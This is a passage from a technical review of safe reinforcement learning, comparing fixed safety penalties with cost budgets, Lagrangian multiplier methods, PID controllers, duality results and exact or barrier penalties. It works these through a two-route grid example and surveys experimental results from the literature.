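Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, tried to derive the penalty from the environment instead of guessing it. They wanted the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task reward. They assumed that there is no discounting and that unsafe states end the episode, and they defined a safe policy as one that minimises the chance of ending in an unsafe state.

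Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of avoiding unsafe states. For any two policies, there is some state from which these chances differ the most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues put C at 1 when actions always work as intended and near 0 when they hardly matter. The Minmax penalty is

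R̄_min = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The agent receives R̄_min on entering an unsafe state, in place of the usual reward. The formula resembles the threshold calculation with pessimistic numbers. (R_max − R_min) × D is about the most by which the returns of two policies can differ, and C is the least by which their risks differ.

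Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states. The agent starts one move from an unsafe state and two moves from the goal, and each move gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy is to enter it, because that ends the episode one move sooner. The goal becomes the better choice only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2, the total reward for walking to the goal. With D = 2, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives exactly −2. If moves go wrong with probability p, C falls to 1 − 2p for p below one half, and the penalty grows. The agent can then also get stuck on the way to the goal, which makes the unsafe state more attractive as a way to avoid further negative rewards.

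Their main theorem is that, for all task rewards, the best policy is safe if the reward for unsafe states is below R̄_min and unsafe if that reward is above R̄_min.

The two-route grid is a counterexample to the second part. If the agent can only choose between the two routes, D is 9 and C is 0.02. Rewards for a single step range from −1 to 49, because the agent gains 50 and loses 1 on the last step. The formula gives −50 × 9 / 0.02 = −22,500. A penalty of that size makes the long route best, but so does a penalty of 200.

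The second part would be false even if it claimed only that a smaller penalty is unsafe for some task rewards. The least favourable rewards in this range give 49 for every step of the short route and −1 for every step of the long one, which raises the threshold to about 12,600. A penalty between 12,600 and 22,500 is therefore safe for every task reward in the range, even though it is smaller than the formula requires. The definition of C is also flawed. Read literally, it gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in any maze with two safe paths, which makes the penalty infinite. The definition makes sense only for pairs of policies whose risks differ.

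The team later amended the theorem. On a poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) state only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound based on D and C. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Anyone who uses the 2023 formula should treat it as a cautious upper estimate.

The 2023 algorithm tracks the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates seen so far, so the agent never has to compute D or C. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with either the lowest value estimate minus the highest (V_min − V_max) or the lowest reward (R_min), whichever is lower. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this idea and point out that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

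The shortcut treats C as 1, which can make the penalty too small. On the two-route grid, an agent with accurate values would have a V_max of 49, one step from the goal, and a V_min of −1, the lowest reward. Its lava penalty would be about 50, a third of what the grid requires. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow in random environments, because each accident lowers the value estimates. But a 2% risk barely lowers the average value of the cell beside the lava, so on this grid the penalty would grow only if estimates were inaccurate early in training or each fall caused a large update.

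The algorithm did well in their own experiments. One used a small lava grid where a random move replaced the agent's action a quarter of the time, and the agent gained 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. The team tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and averaged 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The learned penalty also grew as moves became more random, whereas in the two-route grid a higher risk lowers the threshold. The results differ because random moves make every path near the lava risky, even the careful ones, so a careful policy removes less of the risk.

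The larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple robot had to drive to a goal, and the team modified the task so that any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared the learned penalty with plain TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and with two constrained methods whose budget they set to zero. Over 10 seeds, the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. The comparison shows that a penalty of 1 was too small and that the constrained methods performed poorly with a zero budget. It didn't include a well-chosen fixed penalty, though, and simply trying 10 or 50 might have worked as well as learning the penalty.

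The results were weaker on the original version of the task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. This breaks the theorem's assumption that unsafe states end the episode. The agent received the penalty at every step inside a hazard. It still had fewer violations than the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward.

### How sensitive trained agents are

The best-known comparison of fixed penalties, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents using TRPO with penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. In its Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and built up a huge constraint cost. With 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn reward.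 Achiam and colleagues used this to argue for a method that sets the coefficient automatically. The result shows that the usable range was narrow or absent, but not which, because they tested no coefficient between 1 and 5.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, searched much more finely. They trained PPO on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the last. With 10 seeds per setting, this took 2,000 training runs of 35 million steps each. The best coefficient and the amount of reward given up for safety both depended heavily on the task.

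In a task where a robot drives to goals among hazards, the coefficient that Spoor and colleagues selected for a cost limit of 25 gave an average return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. The coefficient for a limit of 10 reduced the cost by two thirds, to 8.5, but also reduced the return by about three quarters, to 5.8. In a circle task, the coefficients selected for the same two limits gave returns of 45.2 and 43.4, both at costs below 5. In a third task, where the robot has to press buttons, the coefficient for the limit of 10 gave an average cost of 11.4, which was still over the limit, even though the robot had almost stopped doing its task and had a return of just 0.3.

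Camera-based agents show the same sensitivity. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, tested PPO with cost coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The results covered a wide range of trade-offs, with lower cost accompanied by lower reward. The main experiments used an arbitrary coefficient of 1, which still gave the highest reward of any method that stayed within the budget on two of the benchmark's levels, so a fixed penalty can compete when its size happens to suit the task.

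The usable range was also narrow for one language model. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots on a reward that combines scores for nine skills, each between 0 and 1, with a penalty for safety violations. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 0.43. A penalty of 0.1 reduced it to 0.13 and preserved the improvement in skills. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the total reward below zero early on and destabilised training, even though all the skill scores were on the same scale.

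A penalty can also produce a safe controller that is more cautious than necessary. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to steer a simulated vehicle along a winding path that sometimes left the permitted lane, so a safe controller had to depart from the path. They used 10 seeds and tested each controller in 1,000 episodes. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of episodes were safe, and the typical sideways error was 0.53 metres. With a high penalty, every episode was safe, but the error rose to 1.11 metres. Safety did not require this much error, because Yun and colleagues' own method, which uses a model of the vehicle to correct unsafe actions before they take effect, was also safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53 metres.

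## Stating a cost budget and letting training set the penalty

A designer who uses a fixed penalty chooses how heavily to penalize harm, but learns only after training how much harm the agent causes. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can check before training which penalty matches a given safety requirement. Constrained methods therefore take the cost budget, a limit on harm, as an input and adjust the penalty during training.

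### The Lagrangian and the training loop

The problem is still to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. The usual method combines the return and the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

L is the return minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

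Training reverses the order by choosing λ first and then looking for the best policy. While λ stays constant, so does the term λd, and the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc. L changes with λ at the rate −(J_c − d), so lowering L means raising λ when the cost is over the budget and reducing it when there is slack. This gives a loop of four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording reward and cost separately.
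2. Estimate the expected return and the expected cost per episode from the batch.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm, such as PPO, to increase return − λ × cost.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(cost − d)) and go back to step 1.

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. A negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm, so the update takes the maximum with 0. λ usually starts at 0, so the agent begins by training on reward alone.

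Solving for the best λ at each update would push it to one extreme or the other, because L is a straight line in λ. For a given policy, the lowest point is always at one end: 0 if the policy is within the budget, or the largest allowed value if it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing response "bang-bang". Small steps avoid it because λ then reflects the costs of many past policies.

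A budget of zero causes a different problem. No policy has a negative cost, so λ can rise but never fall, and the increase from a few accidents early in training is permanent. This may partly explain why the constrained methods did badly with a zero budget in the Safety Gym tests by Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

### The two-route grid with a 1% budget

Let q be the probability that the agent takes the short route. Its expected return is 41 + 3.04q and its expected cost is 0.02q. A budget of 0.01 allows q to be at most one half, so the best policy takes the short route with probability one half and has an expected return of 42.52.

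A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this policy, because the agent always takes the short route when the penalty is below the threshold of 152 and the long route when it is above. At exactly 152, both routes are worth 41 after the penalty, so every value of q is equally good and the penalty doesn't push q toward one half.

Now suppose the designer runs the loop with η = 1000, the agent finds the best route for the current λ at every update, and the cost estimates are exact. The short route exceeds the budget by 0.01, which raises λ by 10. The long route is 0.01 under the budget, which lowers λ by 10.

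| Update | λ | Best route | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.02 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | short | 0.02 | 20 |
| 16 | 150 | short | 0.02 | 160 |
| 17 | 160 | long | 0 | 150 |
| 18 | 150 | short | 0.02 | 160 |

From the 16th update on, λ alternates between 150 and 160, and the agent alternates between the routes. The average cost is 0.01, which meets the budget exactly, and the average return is 42.52. But no single policy in the sequence is right, because half of them make the agent fall twice as often as the budget allows and the other half earn 1.52 points less than the average return. A smaller η narrows the swings in λ, but the agent still switches routes whenever λ crosses 152.

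A smaller η also means more falls before λ reaches 152. λ is η times the total excess over the budget so far, so that excess must first add up to 152/η. With 100 episodes per update, that is about 15 falls over the budget when η is 1000 and about 152 when η is 100.

Real cost estimates are noisy. With 50 episodes per update, an agent on the short route has no falls in 36% of its batches. Each of these batches lowers λ by 10, even though the policy's expected cost is twice the budget. λ still rises by an average of 10 per update, but unevenly.

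The alternation disappears if the agent keeps some randomness. Suppose training adds soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, applied only to the choice of route, with a temperature of 1. The probability of taking the short route then falls gradually as λ rises, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at λ = 152. With η = 1000, λ settles at 152 and the agent takes each route half the time. If the temperature is below 0.05, the agent alternates again.

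### Which checkpoint to deploy

Engineers normally save the policy at intervals during training and deploy one of these checkpoints, whose cost can differ from the average over many updates. The training curve for the two-route grid would show an average cost of 1%, exactly the budget, but the last checkpoint has a cost of either 2% or 0. An engineer therefore has to freeze each candidate and measure its cost on fresh episodes.

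If no single checkpoint is good enough, the engineer can keep two and pick one at random at the start of each episode. Suppose the safer checkpoint has cost a, the riskier one has cost b, and the budget d lies between them. Using the riskier one with probability (d − a)/(b − a) makes the average cost equal d. On the grid, this probability is one half and the return is 42.52. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. It makes no difference to a company that cares about its yearly number of falls. But a passenger who faces a 1% risk before the checkpoint is picked faces either a 2% risk or none afterward.

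Engineers also often switch off a policy's randomness for deployment by making it take its most probable action every time. A near-optimal policy on the grid that takes the short route 51% of the time would then take it on every trip. Engineers therefore have to measure the cost of the policy in the form they will deploy.

### Adding the multiplier to deep reinforcement learning

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adds the multiplier to actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). The method, RCPO, trains the critic on r − λc, so the critic's estimates include the penalty. The agent can then learn from part of an episode, without waiting for the total cost at the end.

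RCPO also handles limits that are not simple sums, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. To guide the policy, the critic learns from a discounted sum of the torque at each step, while the λ update uses the real constraint. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so λ stays nearly constant while the other two learn. Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the limit. They did not prove that this policy has the highest return.

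They tried RCPO on a grid much like the two-route one, where a Mars rover crosses from one corner to another and shorter paths pass more rocks. With the crash probability limited to 1% or 50%, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version that computed the Lagrangian from whole episodes. They also set a 25% limit on the average torque of six simulated robots and compared RCPO with fixed coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, 0.00001 left the torque at 41%, while 0.1 reduced it to 14% but also reduced the reward to about zero. RCPO's torque was 27%, slightly over the limit, and it earned about half the unconstrained reward. On a two-legged walker, the fixed coefficient of 0.1 gave a higher reward and a lower torque than RCPO. Neighbouring coefficients differed by a factor of at least 1,000, so these results are weak evidence of how RCPO compares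 with a well-chosen fixed penalty.

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues introduced as a baseline for Safety Gym, is now the most familiar version. It replaces PPO's reward advantage A_R, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected, with A_R − λA_C, where A_C measures how much more cost the action led to than expected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes only small code changes. Ray and colleagues were surprised that this simple approach did better than constrained policy optimisation, which calculates a new coefficient from scratch at every update.

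*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also recommends training separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic of r − λc becomes out of date whenever λ changes quickly. It further recommends dividing the objective by 1 + λ, so that at λ = 152 the reward has a weight of 1/153 and the cost 152/153. Without the division, a large λ would produce very large policy updates and could destabilise training.

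### Why the multiplier oscillates

In practice a policy changes gradually, and λ lags behind it. Suppose training on the two-route grid adjusts q, the probability of the short route, a little at a time. While λ is below 152, q rises. When λ reaches 152, q stops rising, but it is now well above one half, so the cost is over the budget and λ keeps rising. This pushes q down, and λ peaks when q returns to one half. By then λ is far above 152, so q keeps falling and the agent becomes too cautious. The peak in λ comes a quarter of a cycle after the peak in cost.

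Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag in their training curves and recognised it from control engineering. λ is a running sum of past excesses, and a controller that responds only to such a sum, known as an integral controller, tends to overshoot. They replaced it with a PID controller, the standard design in industry, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

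The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, which damps the cycle. On the grid, return and cost are both linear in q, so nothing else damps it. The derivative term responds only to rises in cost, even while the policy is within the budget. The sum is still needed because λ must stay at 152 when the excess is zero, and the other two terms are then zero.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues also removed the oscillations by making K_I very large, but λ then jumped between extremes and the return fell. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, a simulated four-legged robot kept a high return and its cost stayed much closer to the limit. The derivative term slowed the cost's approach to the limit and stopped it from overshooting.

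The training still depends on the units of reward and cost. If every reward on the two-route grid were ten times larger, λ would have to reach 1,520. At η = 1000, that would take over 150 updates instead of 16. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1.

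Very strict budgets make overshooting worse, because λ can rise much faster than it falls. Suppose the budget on the grid is 0.1%, and an untrained agent falls in half of its episodes for the first ten updates. With η = 1000, λ climbs to 4,990. Once the agent is safe, λ falls by only 1 per update, so it needs more than 4,800 updates to get back to 152. The agent takes the long route all that time, although the budget allows the short one in 5% of episodes. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, describe this problem for a required safety of 99.9%. They stop adding to the sum while the violation is large and let the proportional term correct it. They also tested the method on a real mobile robot, which avoided a moving obstacle.

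*CSPO*, the 2026 method whose warning about large coefficients came up earlier, reduces the lag by changing the policy update. When the policy is over budget, *CSPO* measures how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters. From that it estimates the shortest step back to the budget, and it adds enough to λ to cover a chosen fraction f of that step:

effective λ = λ + f × excess / (steepness)²

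On the grid, the cost changes by 0.02 for each unit of q. An agent that always takes the short route exceeds the budget by 0.01, so the extra term is 25f. With a step size of 1, this moves q by 0.5f towards one half, which is the intended fraction f of the distance. The extra term is smaller where the cost is steep, so the policy doesn't jump far past the boundary. The term is zero once the policy is within the budget, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. With f = 0, the method is PPO-Lagrangian.

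On nine simulated tasks, CSPO generally violated its limits less often and recovered faster than the other methods. On a humanoid robot, it took on average 2.3 epochs (rounds of training) to get back within the limit where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep. CSPO still needs tuning, since the tests used f = 0.85 for running robots and 0.3 for navigation. It also relies on a good estimate of how steep the cost is, which is hard to get when accidents are rare, as on the two-route grid.

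The evidence for the PID controller is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning, and in CSPO's tests the PID version got far less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all four navigation tasks. *LOCU* (2026) tried PID multipliers on a task with several constraints, and only a narrow range of settings kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both kinds of multiplier as special cases of a more general controller, which oscillated less in simulation. A proportional term is easy to add and worth trying, but its settings don't carry over reliably from one task to another.

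### Why randomised policies matter

In the original problem, the opponent picks λ after the policy is chosen. The training loop reverses this order, which can raise the problem's optimal value but never lower it. The increase is called the duality gap. If there is a gap, the loop's target is a return that no policy within the budget can reach.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP has no duality gap if policies may randomise, rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies and any weighted average of their frequencies, there is a third policy with exactly those frequencies,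 so its return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget.

In the grid, randomisation closes the gap between the best return within the budget and the value of the reversed problem. For a given λ, the highest value of L is the larger of 41 + 0.01λ and 44.04 − 0.01λ. This is lowest at λ = 152, where it equals 42.52, the return of the coin-tossing policy. If the agent had to commit to one route, the best return within the budget would be 41, but the reversed problem would still give 42.52, so the gap would be 1.52.

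The result nearly holds for neural networks that can imitate any policy closely. If the network's action probabilities can come within ε of any policy's in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues caution that commonly used networks often don't qualify, because they output only the mean of the action distribution and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a network can't pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, because the mean of the two is straight ahead.

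They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, a safe one and an unsafe one on the shorter path. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the exact best path for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they used a single policy-gradient step per update.

The gap can also be positive when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and asks for a policy that is safe in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range, and zero when that probability is fixed. The environment that is worst for the return may differ from the one that is worst for the cost, so one set of visit frequencies no longer describes both.

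### The argument over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, and their main example is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Since cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, the answer is the largest x allowed. For ε = 0.5 this is π/6, or 30 degrees, where cos x is 0.866.

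With a fixed penalty c, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is at its largest. No value of c gives the true solution, 30 degrees. The multiplier for that solution is 0.577, and with that penalty the curve is highest at 30 degrees.

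The usual multiplier update doesn't solve this problem either. Ramirez and colleagues report that it oscillates or gets stuck at an end. When they added a large proportional term, as in a PID controller, it converged to the right answer at every limit they tried.

This doesn't contradict the result of Paternain and colleagues, because the cosine problem requires a single x. If randomising were allowed, one could choose 0 half the time and π/2 the other half. The averages of sin x and cos x would then both be 0.5, which meets the constraint and is much better than the earlier cosine of 0.866. The gap would be zero, and the right multiplier would be 1, the value at which the two endpoints tie. The cosine example therefore applies to a CMDP when the controller has to be deterministic or its network can't represent the necessary mixture. The zero-gap theorem applies when the policy can randomise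 freely and the designer cares about averages.

Even when the gap is zero, a fixed penalty may not produce the right policy, as the tie at 152 shows. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a general reason in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Many constrained problems need a randomised policy, but a problem without constraints always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. At the correct λ, these two policies must therefore tie, and knowing λ doesn't help to tell them apart.

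In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. The best policy chooses each available move with probability one half. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step at each site earns that site's own weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

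Ramirez and colleagues also make a practical case for letting training set the penalty. They trained a classifier under the condition that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients from 0 to 100, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a multiplier, λ, instead, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size. The successful runs all ended with λ between 1.83 and 1.86. The fixed coefficients missed that range because the nonzero values were more than a factor of two apart, with none between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty, so the experiment shows only that the usable range was narrow. Training with a multiplier took 5% longer per run, which is much less than the extra time needed to search for a coefficient.

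Their last argument is that a budget improves accountability. Anyone who raises it from 1% to 2% is openly deciding to accept more falls, while lowering a penalty from 200 to 150 has the same kind of effect on the grid but can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, and it holds even for problems where a fixed penalty would find the best policy.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

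Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem of the tie by never freezing λ. During training, the agent receives λ as an input alongside the state and learns a good policy for many values of λ, using any standard algorithm. After deployment, the policy network stays fixed, but λ continues to change with the measured costs. λ therefore tracks how far the agent is ahead of or behind its requirement, and the agent switches behaviour accordingly.

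They proved that the long-run averages then meet every constraint with probability 1, and that the reward is within a margin proportional to η of the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack, and that the network has learned the best response to each λ. In a simulated version of the monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met their time requirements. The ordinary loop can also meet the requirements on average if it keeps running, but it has to relearn its behaviour each time λ changes. In the three-state example, the policy switched about 8,000 batches after λ crossed the threshold.

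On the two-route grid, a deployed agent could update λ after every episode with η = 1000. Each trip without a fall would lower λ by 10, to a minimum of 0, and each fall would raise it by 990. The agent would take the short route until it fell, then the long route for at least 84 trips, and then the short one again. It would fall in about 0.7% of episodes, which is within the budget. Because λ rises only after a fall, this approach makes sense for harms that accumulate, such as wear or energy use, but does little to protect a robot that a single fall would destroy.

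### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit quantities the designer wants to discourage but has no specific limit for, such as jerky movement. A budget would force the designer to invent a threshold, and the agent would gain nothing by reducing the quantity further once it was below that threshold.

A penalty is also right when harm has a known price. If a fall on the two-route grid causes no harm beyond a repair that costs 100 points, the short route is worth 42.04 after repairs and the long route is worth 41. The agent should then take the short route every time, and a 1% budget would only lower the owner's income.

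Fixed penalties can also work well when the budget is zero and a safe way to do the task exists. Any penalty above 152 then gives the best policy on the grid, so the designer can choose from a wide range and avoid a multiplier that can never decrease. The case for a multiplier is strongest when the limit is firm but above zero, and when the policy can randomise or the costs change smoothly enough for a single policy to meet the limit exactly.

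## Penalising only what exceeds the budget, and enforcing hard limits

A fixed penalty applies to every fall, including those the budget allows, so it can't reliably produce the half-and-half policy that is best on the two-route grid with a 1% budget. A designer can get this policy by penalising only the risk above the budget.

Suppose training subtracts a penalty of κ × max(0, risk − 0.01) from the expected return. An agent that takes the short route with probability q has an expected return of 41 + 3.04q and a risk of 0.02q. The penalty is zero until q reaches 0.5, so raising q up to that point improves the result. Beyond it, raising q by 0.1 still adds 0.304 to the expected return, but it also adds 0.002κ to the penalty, which is more than 0.304 for any κ above 152. The best policy therefore takes the short route exactly half the time, whether κ is 200 or 2,000. Optimisation researchers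 call this an exact penalty, because a large enough finite coefficient gives exactly the solution of the constrained problem.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, which is a reason to set κ well above the threshold. Wolf and colleagues proved that a policy whose penalised return is within ε of the best exceeds the budget by at most ε/(κ − λ\*), where λ\* is the correct multiplier. With ε = 0.1 points, the excess on the grid is at most 0.21 percentage points when κ = 200 and at most 0.01 when κ = 1,152.

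Noisy risk estimates are a reason not to raise κ too far. The penalty depends on the average risk, which the training code has to estimate from a batch of episodes. The code penalises each fall by κ if the estimate is over the budget and by nothing if it is under. With 50 episodes per batch, a single fall puts the estimate at 2%, which is over the budget. The policy settles where the penalty applies in a fraction 152/κ of the batches, since the average penalty per fall is then 152. For κ = 1,520, this is one batch in ten, which corresponds to a true risk of 0.21%, about a fifth of the budget. With the same κ and 5,000 episodes per batch, the risk settles at about 0.8%.

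A quadratic charge, (κ/2) × (excess)², avoids the sudden jump at the limit because the effective penalty per fall is κ times the excess, which grows smoothly from zero. But the agent keeps taking more risk until that penalty reaches 152, so it always overshoots the budget, by 152/κ. With κ = 100,000, it overshoots by 0.15 percentage points, for a total risk of 1.15%. If κ is below 15,200, the charge is too weak and the agent takes the short route every time.

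### A quadratic penalty on FrozenLake

Wolf and colleagues used a quadratic penalty in their FrozenLake experiment. The agent had to explore by spreading its visits over states and actions as evenly as possible while avoiding four holes in the middle of the map. It received no reward for reaching a goal. Each visit to a hole had a cost of 50, every other visit had a cost of −0.001, and the average cost had to be at most zero, which allows about one hole visit in 50,000.

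They compared the penalty with a primal-dual method, which learns a multiplier, using 10 seeds for each and first tuning the primal-dual method's learning rates, momentum and batch sizes. The primal-dual method kept oscillating around the limit, while the penalty method held much steadier. Over the last 1,000 epochs across all runs, the average cost was at most 0.01 in 92% of the penalty method's checkpoints but only 51% of the primal-dual method's. This difference matters to an engineer who has to deploy a single checkpoint. The tolerance is generous, though, since an average cost of 0.01 allows 11 times as many hole visits as the limit itself.

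The size of the coefficient had little effect on the final policy once it was large enough. Coefficients from 0.005 to 100 led to nearly the same amount of exploration, but training took longer with larger ones, rising from about 2,200 epochs with the smallest to 10,000 with the largest. The grid experiments tested only exploration, so it is unclear whether the choice of coefficient would matter as little in an ordinary task with a reward.

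### Penalties that act before the limit

P3O, a method from 2022, adds an exact penalty to PPO. For each candidate update, it adds the expected change in cost to the excess cost in the latest batch. If the sum is positive, P3O subtracts κ times the sum from PPO's objective. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, object that κ must exceed the correct multiplier and that such a large coefficient can magnify estimation errors.

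P3O also gives the agent no reason to stay well below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute unstable training near the boundary to this. Their method, IP3O, keeps the penalty proportional to the excess x when the policy is over the budget, but replaces the zero penalty below the budget with α(e^(x/α) − 1). This term is negative when x is negative, so the agent gets a bonus for staying under the budget. The bonus levels off as the agent moves further below the budget, so the agent has little to gain by abandoning the task for a larger one.

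Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O solves the constrained problem whenever its coefficient η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The two-route grid is a counterexample. With α = 0.01, the best policy's risk is below the budget by 0.01 × ln(η/152), so it is 0.73% at η = 200 and zero once η passes about 413. At η = 152, the half-and-half policy only ties with every riskier one. IP3O therefore builds in a safety margin whose size the designer must set through η and α.

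The IP3O experiments show the same sensitivity. On two simulated running robots, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while α = 0.5 kept the cost under control. The experiments used a different α for each of three benchmark suites, so some of IP3O's low violation totals may come from tuning.

P2BPO starts penalising the agent before it reaches the limit. It uses the softplus function, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), a smoothed version of max(0, x), where x is the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. At the limit, the penalty rises half as steeply as it does far above it. A larger β brings the function closer to max(0, x). Dey and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent may touch two hazards. An exact penalty applies only to paths that touch more than two, while softplus also gives a small penalty to a path that touches two.

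P2BPO also adjusts the coefficient in front of the softplus during training, much as a multiplier method does. The published error bound is for a version without this coefficient. On the two-route grid, that version would penalise each fall by less than one point, so the agent would stay on the short route.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (PCPO; Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified logarithmic barrier. A plain barrier adds a penalty of −(1/τ) × ln(slack), where slack is the unused budget. This penalty becomes infinite as the slack reaches zero, so training has to start from a policy that is already within the budget. PCPO replaces the last part of the curve with a straight line of slope τ that continues past the limit, so an unsafe policy has a finite penalty and a clear direction in which to improve.

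On the two-route grid, τ has to exceed 152, or even the steepest part of the barrier is too weak. With τ = 200, the barrier gives almost exactly the right policy but very little early warning, because the penalty at a risk of 0.9% is only 5 points per fall. It helps to count falls per hundred episodes instead, which lowers the threshold for τ to 1.52, and τ = 10 then gives a risk of 0.93%.

The next table shows the best policy's risk on the two-route grid under each penalty, with exact cost estimates and each fall counted separately.

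| Charge | With a smaller coefficient | With a larger coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, as in P3O | 1% (κ = 200) | 1% (κ = 1,000) |
| Quadratic | 1.15% (κ = 100,000) | 1.02% (κ = 1,000,000) |
| Bonus for slack, as in IP3O, α = 0.01 | 0.73% (η = 200) | 0% (η = 1,000) |
| Softplus, as in P2BPO but with a constant coefficient, β = 1,000 | 1.12% (κ = 200) | 0.83% (κ = 1,000) |
| Extended log barrier, as in PCPO | 0.997% (τ = 200) | 0.999% (τ = 1,000) |

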